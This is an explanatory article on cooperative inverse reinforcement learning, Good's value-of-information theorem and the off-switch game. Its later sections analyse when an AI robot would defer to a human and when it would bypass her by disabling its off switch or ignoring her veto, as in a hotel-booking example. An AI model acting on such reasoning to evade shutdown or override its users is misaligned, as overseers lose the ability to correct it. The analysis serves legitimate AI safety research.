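# Does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning guarantee that AI agents will always value learning from humans?

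## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and what does it claim about learning?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person but doesn't know at first what the person wants. The model is a game with two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" stands for any AI agent. Both players earn the same reward, which is determined by the human's preferences, and only the human knows those preferences. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model. Later papers also call it an assistance game.

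CIRL matters to AI safety because it seems to give a robot a reason to learn from the human, who knows something the robot needs. A machine with a fixed objective has no reason to ask anyone whether that objective is right. Proponents argue that a CIRL robot will learn from people, ask them questions and accept their corrections without anyone having to program each habit separately. Some philosophers and safety researchers doubt that this argument applies to every advanced agent.

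### Working out what someone wants by watching

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to whatever happens, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from somebody's behaviour and works out which reward function would explain it. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019), a co-author of the CIRL paper, imagines a robot watching a woman called Harriet accept the window seat that an airline has given her. If she cared a lot about aisle seats, she would probably have checked the seat map, so the robot assigns a higher probability to her being indifferent or preferring the window. Pieter Abbeel, another co-author, used IRL to teach model helicopters aerobatics, and by Russell's account they ended up flying better than the human expert.

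Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. The first is that a robot that adopts a coffee drinker's reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot one permanent objective, getting reward for the human, so that it treats her taste for coffee as a fact about her.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does her task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching. But people with a learner in the room slow down, explain the steps, and show where the spare coffee is and what to do when someone leaves the pot on the hot plate. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL can't represent any of this because it models the person as the only decision-maker and the robot as a spectator, whereas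 CIRL models both as players in a game.

### The game, part by part

A CIRL game consists of:

- S, the set of possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the two act in state s;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one and stays the same throughout;
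- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which both players receive;
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of the possible starting states and reward parameters, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and parameter θ. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the current state, both act, and each sees what the other did. θ determines how the robot is scored, but the robot never observes its score. Its policy can depend only on the states and actions so far, so it can learn about θ only from what the human does.

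The robot's probabilities for the different values of θ before it sees a piece of evidence are its prior, and its probabilities afterwards are its posterior. The rule for updating the prior to the posterior is conditionalization. On learning E, the agent replaces its probability for each hypothesis A with the probability of A given E, which is p(A and E) / p(E). It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the action's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In CIRL, utility is the discounted sum of rewards.

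Planning is usually very hard when two agents know different things, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. In the worst case, the computing time grows doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for every θ she might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cook who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. One possible rule is for her to prepare bread if she wants the sandwich and tomatoes if she wants the soup.

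The coordinator is a single agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the world's state is hidden. An agent in a POMDP can act optimally without remembering its history, as long as it keeps its current probabilities for the hidden state. Here only θ is hidden, and the coordinator knows exactly as much about θ as the robot does. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's choice depends only on its belief about θ and the state of the world.

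Solving the game still takes a lot of computation, because the coordinator has to consider every rule it might give the human. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Malik and colleagues removed this factor by computing the human's best reply directly. Their method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, if the robot knows how likely she is to make them.

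The coordinator is a fiction that represents what the two players could achieve if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow such an agreement. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version of the game in which the human and assistant learn separately, without such an agreement. Its algorithms guarantee, in the long run, only about 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Claims about what "the" CIRL robot does describe optimal play, which real pairs of players will only approximate.

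### Paperclips and staples

In the 2016 paper's toy example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Before the human acts, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

Suppose first that the robot has to act without seeing anything. The mean of θ is 1/2, so 90 of either item is worth 90 × 1/2 = 45 on average. Fifty of each is worth 50θ + 50(1 − θ) = 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes 50 of each.

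Now suppose the human goes first and makes whatever is worth most to her immediately: two paperclips if θ is above 1/2, two staples if it is below. If the robot sees two paperclips, its posterior for θ becomes uniform between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4. Making ninety paperclips is then worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 on average, 35 percent more than the 50 it could expect without seeing her choice. The calculation for staples is the same.

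She can do better by considering what the robot will infer from her choice. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so if she considers only her own output, she makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, and the robot had understood this to mean that she has almost no preference, it would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have given up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

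She should switch from making two staples to making one of each at the value of θ where both choices lead to the same total value. Two staples from her and 90 from the robot are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each from her and 50 of each from the robot are worth 51. These totals are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry the other switching point is 51/92, about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report these thresholds for the optimal equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone.

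The value of the robot's output in equilibrium follows from these thresholds. The human makes two staples with probability 41/92. The mean of θ is then 41/184, so 90 staples are worth 90 × 143/184 ≈ 69.95. Paperclips give the same figure with the same probability. In the remaining 10/92 of cases the robot makes 50 of each. Altogether:

(82/92) × 69.95 + (10/92) × 50 ≈ 67.78

Teaching the robot lowers her own output only from 1.5 to about 1.494 on average. It also adds little, since nearly all of the gain came from having any demonstration at all. A robot that knew θ exactly would make 50 of each item when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9 and 90 of the better item otherwise. Its output would average 67.78 to two decimals, the same as the equilibrium robot's. The equilibrium robot acts almost exactly as if it knew θ, even though it never learns the exact value.

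When the human makes two staples, the robot's estimate of θ depends on how it thinks she chooses. If it assumes she considers only her own output, its mean for θ is 1/4. If it assumes she plays the equilibrium strategy, the mean is about 0.22. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the robot assumes she chooses this way, the mean is 1/6.

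"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also reports a test of teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. The robot, which ran a standard IRL program, did better after demonstrations that an algorithm had designed to be instructive than after demonstrations that only maximised reward. The "human" was also a program, so the experiment did not test how well real people teach.

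### Where the incentive comes from

The reward function in the example rewards the robot only for making paperclips and staples that the human values, not for becoming more certain about what she values. The robot gains from watching her because what it sees changes what it makes. Its goal is to satisfy her preferences, so Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gets the model slightly wrong when it describes machines whose "only goal should be to learn more about what our preferences are". Learning is worth exactly as much as the better decisions it leads to, so the robot has no reason to learn if its decisions wouldn't improve.

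Not knowing what people want also fails to give the robot an interest in learning when it has no prospect of finding out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the human's demonstrations are over and the robot is on its own, its best policy is to maximise reward for the mean θ in its posterior. It will get no more evidence about θ, so it can't adjust its plan to the true value and can only choose the plan that does best on average. After seeing two paperclips from the human who looks only at her own output, the robot behaves exactly like one that is certain that θ is 3/4. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) makes the general point that a designer can average away uncertainty that nothing will ever resolve, but not uncertainty that further evidence might reduce.

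### Who claims what

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues originally claimed only, in a remark rather than a theorem, that the shared reward "incentivizes the human to teach and the robot to learn" without anyone having to specify teaching or learning as objectives. Slides from a talk by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), went a little further. The first property they list for optimal solutions is an incentive to ask questions. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *AssistanceZero* that assistance games give the assistant an incentive to interact with the user to resolve its uncertainty.

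*Human Compatible* turns the idea into a programme for AI safety. Russell proposes three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He argues that such a machine will let people switch it off. He supports this with the off-switch game, a one-step model in which a robot called Robbie can act, shut itself down or leave the decision to a human, and with the general claim that "information is always useful for improving Robbie's decisions". The "always" depends on a theorem about the value of information that holds only under certain conditions. Russell discusses complications that the model leaves out, such as humans who make mistakes, questions that take time and robots whose prior rules out the truth, and says he is confident that the core idea will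 survive them.

The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI agent might not value learning at all, and that even one that does might not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. He points out that the proof that the robot defers assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update by conditionalization, and has perfect access to human preferences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, also published a critique, which Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 10/3/22* (2022) describes as an attempt to convince Russell's group that its agenda won't work.

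CIRL's theorems are conditional, and Neth questions whether advanced agents will meet the conditions, not whether the mathematics is right. Neth thinks it is up to CIRL's proponents to show that advanced agents very likely will. One could reply that CIRL is a design, not a forecast, so an agent that breaks the conditions isn't a CIRL agent. That reply is fair, but it means the guarantee covers fewer machines, and somebody still has to build one that meets the conditions.

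Developers do not build today's language models this way. Laidlaw and colleagues note that developers usually pretrain a model, fine-tune it, and then train it on human ratings of its responses, which does not encourage it to stay uncertain about what its user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistance-game agent in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. When the agent had built a wall too high and the human removed one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

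"Learning from humans" can mean several things here, and each is supported by different arguments. One meaning is that the agent values information about preferences, in the sense that it expects to choose at least as well with the evidence as without it. The paperclip game supports this, given its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the agent seeks that information from humans. The robot in the game receives a demonstration without asking for it, and its own action in the opening round has no effect. An agent will seek evidence from people only if it can take some action that produces evidence and people are the best source. Russell's principle about human behaviour allows other sources, since Russell counts artifacts and social structures as evidence alongside requests and commands, and a machine could study those for a long time without speaking to anyone.

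Deferring is a further step, in which an agent proposes an action and lets the human decide whether it happens by approving or rejecting it. Neth points out that an agent can value hearing the human's answer and still act against it. The paperclip game doesn't rule this out, because the robot never hands over a decision. It watches the human make two staples, updates its beliefs, and then decides alone what to manufacture.

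## Why would uncertainty make an agent want to learn?

Russell's claim that information is always useful to the robot depends on a theorem that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good considered an agent that can choose an action now or look at some free evidence first. He proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's expected utility is at least as high if it looks first. The value of information is the difference between the two expected utilities.

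The proof works because looking at the evidence doesn't take away any of the agent's options. The agent can still do whatever it would have done without the evidence, and sometimes the evidence will lead it to something better. It can gain this way only if it is uncertain what its user wants and the possibilities it is unsure about call for different actions.

### The proof

Suppose a robot is about to make a drink and is 70 percent sure that its user wants coffee, not tea. The right drink has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot chooses now, it makes coffee, with an expected utility of 0.7. But it could ask her first without losing any utility, and it expects to hear the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever drink she wants.

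Over 100 such mornings, the robot expects her to want coffee on 70 and tea on 30. On the coffee mornings, it expects to hear "coffee" 63 times and "tea" 7 times. On the tea mornings, it expects to hear "tea" 27 times and "coffee" 3 times. So when it hears "coffee", coffee is right 63 times out of 66, and when it hears "tea", tea is right 27 times out of 34. The robot should make whichever drink it hears, and it will be right on 90 mornings out of 100. Without asking, it would make coffee every morning and be right on 70, so asking is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

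The general proof follows the same steps. Let p(θ) be the agent's prior probability for each value of θ, and U(a, θ) the utility of action a if θ is the true value. The expected utility of a is EU(a) = Σ p(θ) U(a, θ), summed over all values of θ. If the agent learns E and conditionalizes on it, the expected utility of a becomes EU(a | E) = Σ p(θ | E) U(a, θ).

An agent that chooses now picks the action with the highest expected utility. Call that action a\*, so that choosing now is worth EU(a\*).

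An agent that looks first will pick the best action for whatever evidence turns up. It doesn't yet know which evidence that will be, so it averages over the possibilities, and choosing later is worth

Σ p(E) × maxₐ EU(a | E)

where the sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence. After any of them, a\* is still one of the options, so the best action is at least as good as a\*:

maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ EU(a\* | E)

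Multiplying both sides by p(E) and adding up over all the evidence gives

Σ p(E) × maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ Σ p(E) × EU(a\* | E)

The left side is the value of choosing later, after seeing the evidence. The right side is the value of seeing the evidence and then doing a\* regardless. This equals EU(a\*), because averaging the posteriors p(θ | E) over the evidence gives back the prior p(θ). So choosing later is worth at least as much as choosing now.

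Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's own version line by line. That version relies on the fact that a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government choosing tax rules for the United States. If it can choose rules for each state separately, it will do at least as well as if it had to choose one set for the whole country, because it could always give every state the same rules.

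Ahmed and Salow also stress that looking first is better only in expectation, judged by the probabilities the agent has before it looks. On the 7 mornings when the user wants coffee and the robot hears "tea", it would have done better not to ask.

### Where the theorem came from

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Someone who wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and everything else she knows about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, both figures are correct, each relative to its own evidence, so it's hard to say why she should prefer the second. Good answered that she can expect to do better by using all her evidence.

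Others proved this before him. Torsell traces the result to a two-page note that Frank Ramsey never published, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Neth also credits the statistician David Blackwell with a similar result from 1951.

Ayer's bettor already has her evidence and only has to decide whether to use it, whereas the coffee robot has to decide whether to get more. Graves (1989) points out that Good treats getting evidence as if it were the same as using evidence the agent already has, and leaves time out of the argument. But an agent deciding whether to ask a question has to predict how the answer will change its mind and what it will do afterwards, so Good's theorem needs an assumption about the agent's opinion of its future self.

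### The conditions

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes several of the proof's hidden assumptions explicit. Together with the assumption about evidence that Ahmed and Salow and others have questioned, the theorem needs five conditions:

1. The agent maximises expected utility. Agents with some other decision rules, such as rules that give extra weight to the worst case, can have reason to refuse free information.
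2. The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the action that is best by its new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither should expect to gain from looking.
3. The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true, and the agent learns which. Hearing "coffee" and hearing "tea" form a partition if the robot always hears one or the other. A glance at a clock with no markings may not, because the range of positions that the glance leaves open can overlap with the range it would have left open if the hand had been slightly further on.
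4. The evidence is free. Getting it costs nothing and changes neither the agent's options nor what they are worth. Skyrms's example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it.
5. The state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent chooses, including whether it chooses to look. If asking the user about tea makes her want tea, the proof no longer applies. It also fails if the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the state, as evidential decision theory allows.

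The fifth condition is easy to miss in the algebra. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz objects that Good's formula for the value of looking is a shortcut, because it weights each piece of evidence E by p(E), the agent's probability for E before it has decided whether to look. That is correct only if the decision to look makes no difference to which evidence is true.

The second condition is stricter than it has to be. Skyrms shows that the agent doesn't need to conditionalize on a sentence it could write down, as long as it trusts its later probabilities. More exactly, its present probability for a proposition, on the supposition that its later probability for it will be x, must also be x. This allows for a robot that hears a mumbled answer and can't say exactly what it heard, but still becomes somewhat more confident that the user wants tea. Skyrms's example of someone who doesn't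 meet this condition is Ulysses, who knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous. He still thinks they are dangerous on the supposition that he'll come to think otherwise, so he is right to avoid the song. A robot that suspects a fault in its own learning process is in a similar position.

### What CIRL needs besides

CIRL needs a sixth condition: the robot must have a correct model of how human behaviour depends on θ. Good's theorem doesn't require this, because it concerns only what the agent expects. A robot that thinks the user's answers are 90 percent reliable will value asking her at 0.2, even if that estimate is wrong. If her answers are actually right only 60 percent of the time, the robot will still make whichever drink she names, so it will be right 60 percent of the time. It could have been right 70 percent of the time by making coffee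 without asking.

In 1931, Hosiasson distinguished expected gains from actual gains. Torsell reconstructs two arguments from her paper, both about someone who places many bets. In the first, Hosiasson assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies and concludes that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as a less-informed one. In the second, she makes no strong assumption about the frequencies and concludes only that the bettor expects to win at least as much with more information. Good's theorem supports the same kind of conclusion as the second argument, so it can explain why a robot would want to ask its user what she wants. To show that the user will be better off as a result, CIRL's proponents also need the robot's probabilities to be about right.

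### Learning something and gaining nothing

An agent weakly values learning if it never expects free evidence to make it worse off, and strictly values learning if it expects the evidence to make it better off. The theorem guarantees only that the agent weakly values learning, and the drinks example shows how much the difference matters.

Let the user's answer have accuracy q, where q is at least one half. If the robot hears "coffee", it makes coffee, as it would have done anyway. If it hears "tea", there are two possible explanations. Either she wants tea and the answer is right, which has probability 0.3q, or she wants coffee and the answer is wrong, which has probability 0.7(1 − q). The robot should switch to tea only if the first is more probable:

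0.3q > 0.7(1 − q), which means q > 0.7

Asking raises the robot's expected utility only if q is above 0.7. In that case, the robot makes whichever drink the answer names, and its expected utility rises from 0.7 to q. If q is 0.7 or less, it can do no better than make coffee whatever the answer, so its expected utility stays at 0.7.

When q is 0.6 and the robot hears "tea", its confidence that she wants coffee drops from 70 percent to about 61 percent. It has learned something about her preferences, but it makes coffee anyway, so the answer had no value. A robot like this is indifferent to asking, and even a slight disadvantage would be enough to stop it from asking.

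Free evidence has positive value unless a single action is best, or tied for best, after every result the agent thinks possible. If q is exactly 0.7 and the robot hears "tea", it now considers tea and coffee equally likely to be right. It loses nothing by sticking with coffee, so the evidence is still worth nothing.

How often evidence has strict value depends partly on how finely the agent can adjust its actions. In Ramsey's note, the agent sets a quantity that can vary continuously, and the best setting shifts a little whenever the probabilities do. Under his assumptions, any evidence that bears on the question is worth something. Suppose the robot is 70 percent sure that the user wants a full measure of milk and otherwise thinks she wants none. It can pour any fraction of a measure, and the drink is worth 1 minus the square of the error. Its best choice is to pour 0.7 of a measure, matching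 its probability that she wants milk. A 60 percent reliable answer was worthless when the robot could only make coffee or tea, but here it moves the best fraction to about 0.78 or 0.61 and raises the drink's average value by about 0.007.

Pieces of evidence that are worthless alone can also be valuable together. In the coffee-or-tea example, suppose that the robot can get two answers that are each 70 percent reliable and whose errors are independent. If both are "tea", it should switch to tea, because the probability that she wants tea and both answers are right is 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147, while the probability that she wants coffee and both are wrong is 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063. The pair is worth the difference, 0.084. Because the first answer alone is worth nothing, a robot that considers only one question at a time would never start asking.

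So even when every condition holds, the agent doesn't always have something to gain from a human's answer. A robot that is 95 percent sure what a person wants gains nothing from one answer that is 90 percent reliable. It may have become that sure from a record of her past orders, since the theorem gives no reason to prefer asking her over using other sources.

### From one agent to a game

Good's theorem is about a single agent, whereas CIRL has two players. If the human's policy stays fixed, the robot faces an ordinary decision problem and the theorem applies directly. But the human may change her policy when she knows that the robot has more information, so the two-player game needs a separate argument.

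Suppose the robot in a CIRL game receives an extra signal about θ, without any loss of reward or any other change to the game. The best pair of policies from the original game is still available, because the human can act as she did before and the robot can ignore the signal. Both players would then earn the same reward as before, so the best pair of policies with the signal must be at least as good as the best pair without it.

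The shared reward matters because it allows one pair of policies to be best for both players. When players' interests conflict, information can hurt the player who gets it. For example, others may refuse to bet against a card player once they know he has seen their hands.

Even with a shared reward, the result holds only for the best pair of policies, not for every equilibrium. Suppose a user is equally likely to want the parcel waiting at the front door or help moving a sofa. She and the robot each choose the front or back door at the same time. If she wants to move the sofa, they both get 4 for meeting at the front, where there's plenty of room, 1 for meeting at the back, and 0 for choosing different doors. If she wants the parcel, they both get 4 if the robot goes to the front and 0 if it goes to the back, whichever door she chooses.

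A robot that doesn't know whether she wants the parcel or the sofa will always go to the front. The chance that she wants the parcel is enough to make going to the front worth at least 2, while going to the back is worth at most 0.5. She can work this out, so she goes to the front when she wants to move the sofa, and they earn 4 every time.

If the robot gets a free and perfectly accurate signal of what she wants, they can both still earn 4 every time by going to the front. But when she wants to move the sofa, the robot now knows there is no parcel to fetch, so it has no reason to go to the front unless it expects her there. This creates a second equilibrium, in which both go to the back door on sofa days. Neither can improve on it alone, because going to the front alone is worth 0. Their average reward in this equilibrium is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5, which is less than they earned without the signal.

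Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real CIRL robot would have to deal with coordination problems. In the sofa example, the robot's information is free and accurate, and the loss comes entirely from the user changing where she goes. From the robot's side, this breaks the fifth condition because her choice of door is part of the world it faces and depends on whether the robot has looked.

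## Does an agent that wants to learn also defer?

Good's theorem gives a robot a reason to hear the human's answer, but leaves the robot free to ignore it. A robot that defers gives up the option of going ahead after a "no", so showing that it has a reason to defer takes a separate proof.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that deferring is the robot's best choice if the human never makes mistakes. Otherwise, whether the robot should defer depends on how sure it is of what she wants and how often she is wrong.

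### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone. In their game the robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. This pays U, the utility of the action to the human.
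- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it would like to do and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, the payoff is U. If she switches it off, the payoff is 0.

As in CIRL, both players receive the same payoff. The human knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U's possible values.

Rejecting an action and switching the robot off are the same move in this game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates them in a larger assistance game, where the human sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences, and the robot can block its own shutdown or cause it.

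Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. Deferring then has an expected utility of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Without deferring, the robot would take the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose lightning operates the switch instead of a person, and the robot stays on with probability p regardless of U. Deferring is worth p × E[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so it is never worth more than the better of those two options. The robot can gain from deferring only if the human's choice depends on U.

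Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity can also take this form:

Δ = min( −E[(1 − π(U))U], E[π(U)U] )

The left expression is what the robot expects to gain from her rejections, compared with acting at once. It is positive if she mostly stops actions that would have hurt her. The right expression is what the robot expects to gain from her approvals, compared with switching itself off.

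### Why a robot defers to someone who is never wrong

A perfectly rational human approves the action if U is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise, so neither expression can be negative. Δ is therefore at least 0, and deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both expressions are greater than 0 and deferring is strictly better. This is Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper.

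In an example from Russell that Neth retells, an assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the booking instead, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the average utility in those cases is 30. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

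Deferring can be better even when the robot has little doubt. In Neth's more confident version, the utility lies between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of deferring has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, which is the expected loss that Alice's veto would prevent (a 10 percent chance of a booking worth −5 on average).

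The published proof averages over the robot's probabilities, but the result also follows without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not give this second proof, though their informal explanation comes close to it: if the human lets the robot act, the action must be good for her, and if she stops it, the action must be bad. The payoffs with a perfectly rational human are:

| | Action is good (U > 0) | Action is bad (U < 0) |
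|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Deferring yields the larger of U and 0 in every case. It is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than acting when the action is bad and better than switching off when the action is good. Decision theorists call this dominance. An agent will prefer deferring here under any decision theory that satisfies dominance, including theories for agents that give extra weight to the worst case or can't put exact probabilities on what Alice wants.

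This second proof requires only that the robot believe Alice's answer will be right and that asking won't change what the booking is worth to her. The robot doesn't have to maximise expected utility or be certain that it will conditionalize, because it has nothing left to decide once Alice has answered. So two of the three assumptions that Neth criticises are unnecessary in the original game, as long as Alice's answer takes effect automatically. Neth notes that if the robot instead hears the answer and then makes its own decision, it might refuse to ask because it expects the information to do harm.

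The proof depends on Alice never being wrong. If she would reject a hotel she'd have liked in even one case, deferring does worse than booking in that case, so deferring no longer dominates. The robot then has to weigh the cases against each other, and its choice again depends on how probable it thinks each one is.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that the car shouldn't give the toddler a way to switch it off. The car knows it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler can't judge whether it is doing so.

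In the extreme case, the robot is certain that U has some particular value u. Deferring is then worth π(u)u. If u is positive, the alternative is to act, and Δ = −u(1 − π(u)). If u is negative, the alternative is to switch off, and Δ = uπ(u). Neither can be above 0, and both are below 0 if the human has any chance of choosing wrongly. A robot that is certain what she wants therefore has nothing to gain by deferring, and something to lose if she is fallible. (The off-switch paper prints these two formulas with their conditions swapped, which would make Δ never negative. The conclusion it draws is still the correct one.)

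Most of the interesting cases have an uncertain robot and a human who is usually right. The off-switch paper models her as noisily rational, with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. If U is 0, she is equally likely to approve or reject. If U equals β, she approves 73 percent of the time, and if U is three times β, 95 percent. She therefore makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake.

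Theorem 2 gives the incentive to defer when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The symbols mean the following:

- σ² measures how unsure the robot is about U.
- π′ is the slope of π, which is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises as U rises. E[π′] is its average over the robot's beliefs. It is high if her answers track what the action is worth to her.
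- |μ| is the size of the robot's best guess about U, ignoring its sign.
- Pr(C) is the probability of a correction, in which the human overrules the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, a correction is a rejection. If μ is negative, it is an approval.

The proof uses the standard result that E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′] when U is normally distributed. If μ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, so subtracting μ gives σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability of a rejection. If μ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch off, so there is nothing to subtract, and μE[π] is −|μ| times the probability of an approval.

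|μ|Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if lightning overruled it as often as the human does. σ²E[π′] is what it gains because she, unlike lightning, responds to U. The robot defers if this gain is larger than the loss.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a slightly different model of error that makes the incentive to defer easier to calculate. Normally distributed noise distorts the human's view of her options. Suppose the noise in her judgement of U has standard deviation τ, and she approves whenever the action looks better than doing nothing. If the robot's belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, its incentive to defer to a human without noise is about 0.083. Raising τ to 1 lowers the incentive to about −0.020, so the robot acts without asking. If the robot's own standard deviation is then raised to 2, the incentive rises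 to about 0.318, because the robot has more to learn from the human even though she is just as unreliable.

Benavoli and colleagues also add a stage in which the robot learns. The human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is, then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or defer to her. The results match those of the original game. If the human is perfectly rational, deferring is always among the robot's best choices. If she sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never optimal. If she sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, deferring may or may not be optimal.

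Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices from a simulated human. Robots that kept some measure of their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and which of three approximations they used made little difference. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utilities, which the researchers compare to using an ordinary neural network, never deferred. It had received the same evidence from the human as the others, so learning from the human was not enough to make it defer.

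Making the robot as uncertain as possible would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying tastes. The robot is most useful to them if its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. More uncertainty than that makes it more willing to defer but less able to pick an action worth proposing, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

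### Misleading signals

Neth slightly changes the confident version of the hotel example so that, whatever Alice wants, her answer is misleading with probability ε. A noisy line might turn her "yes" into "no", or she might lie, deceive herself about what she likes, or have a strategic reason to hide it.

There is a 90 percent chance that Alice wants the hotel, and in that case the booking is worth 45 on average and she approves it with probability 1 − ε. There is a 10 percent chance that she doesn't, and then the booking is worth −5 on average and she approves it with probability ε. So deferring is worth

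0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking outright is still worth 40. Deferring is worse once 41ε is more than 0.5, which happens when ε passes about 1.2 percent.

Now suppose that Rob can hear Alice's answer without being bound by it. If she approves, Rob should book. If she rejects the hotel, there are two possible explanations. Either she wants it and the answer was misleading, which has probability 0.9ε, or she doesn't want it and the answer was right, which has probability 0.1(1 − ε). Booking anyway is better than doing nothing if

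0.9 × ε × 45 > 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5

This also simplifies to 41ε > 0.5. Rob stops wanting to defer at the same point where it starts booking regardless of what Alice says, so her answer is worth nothing to it.

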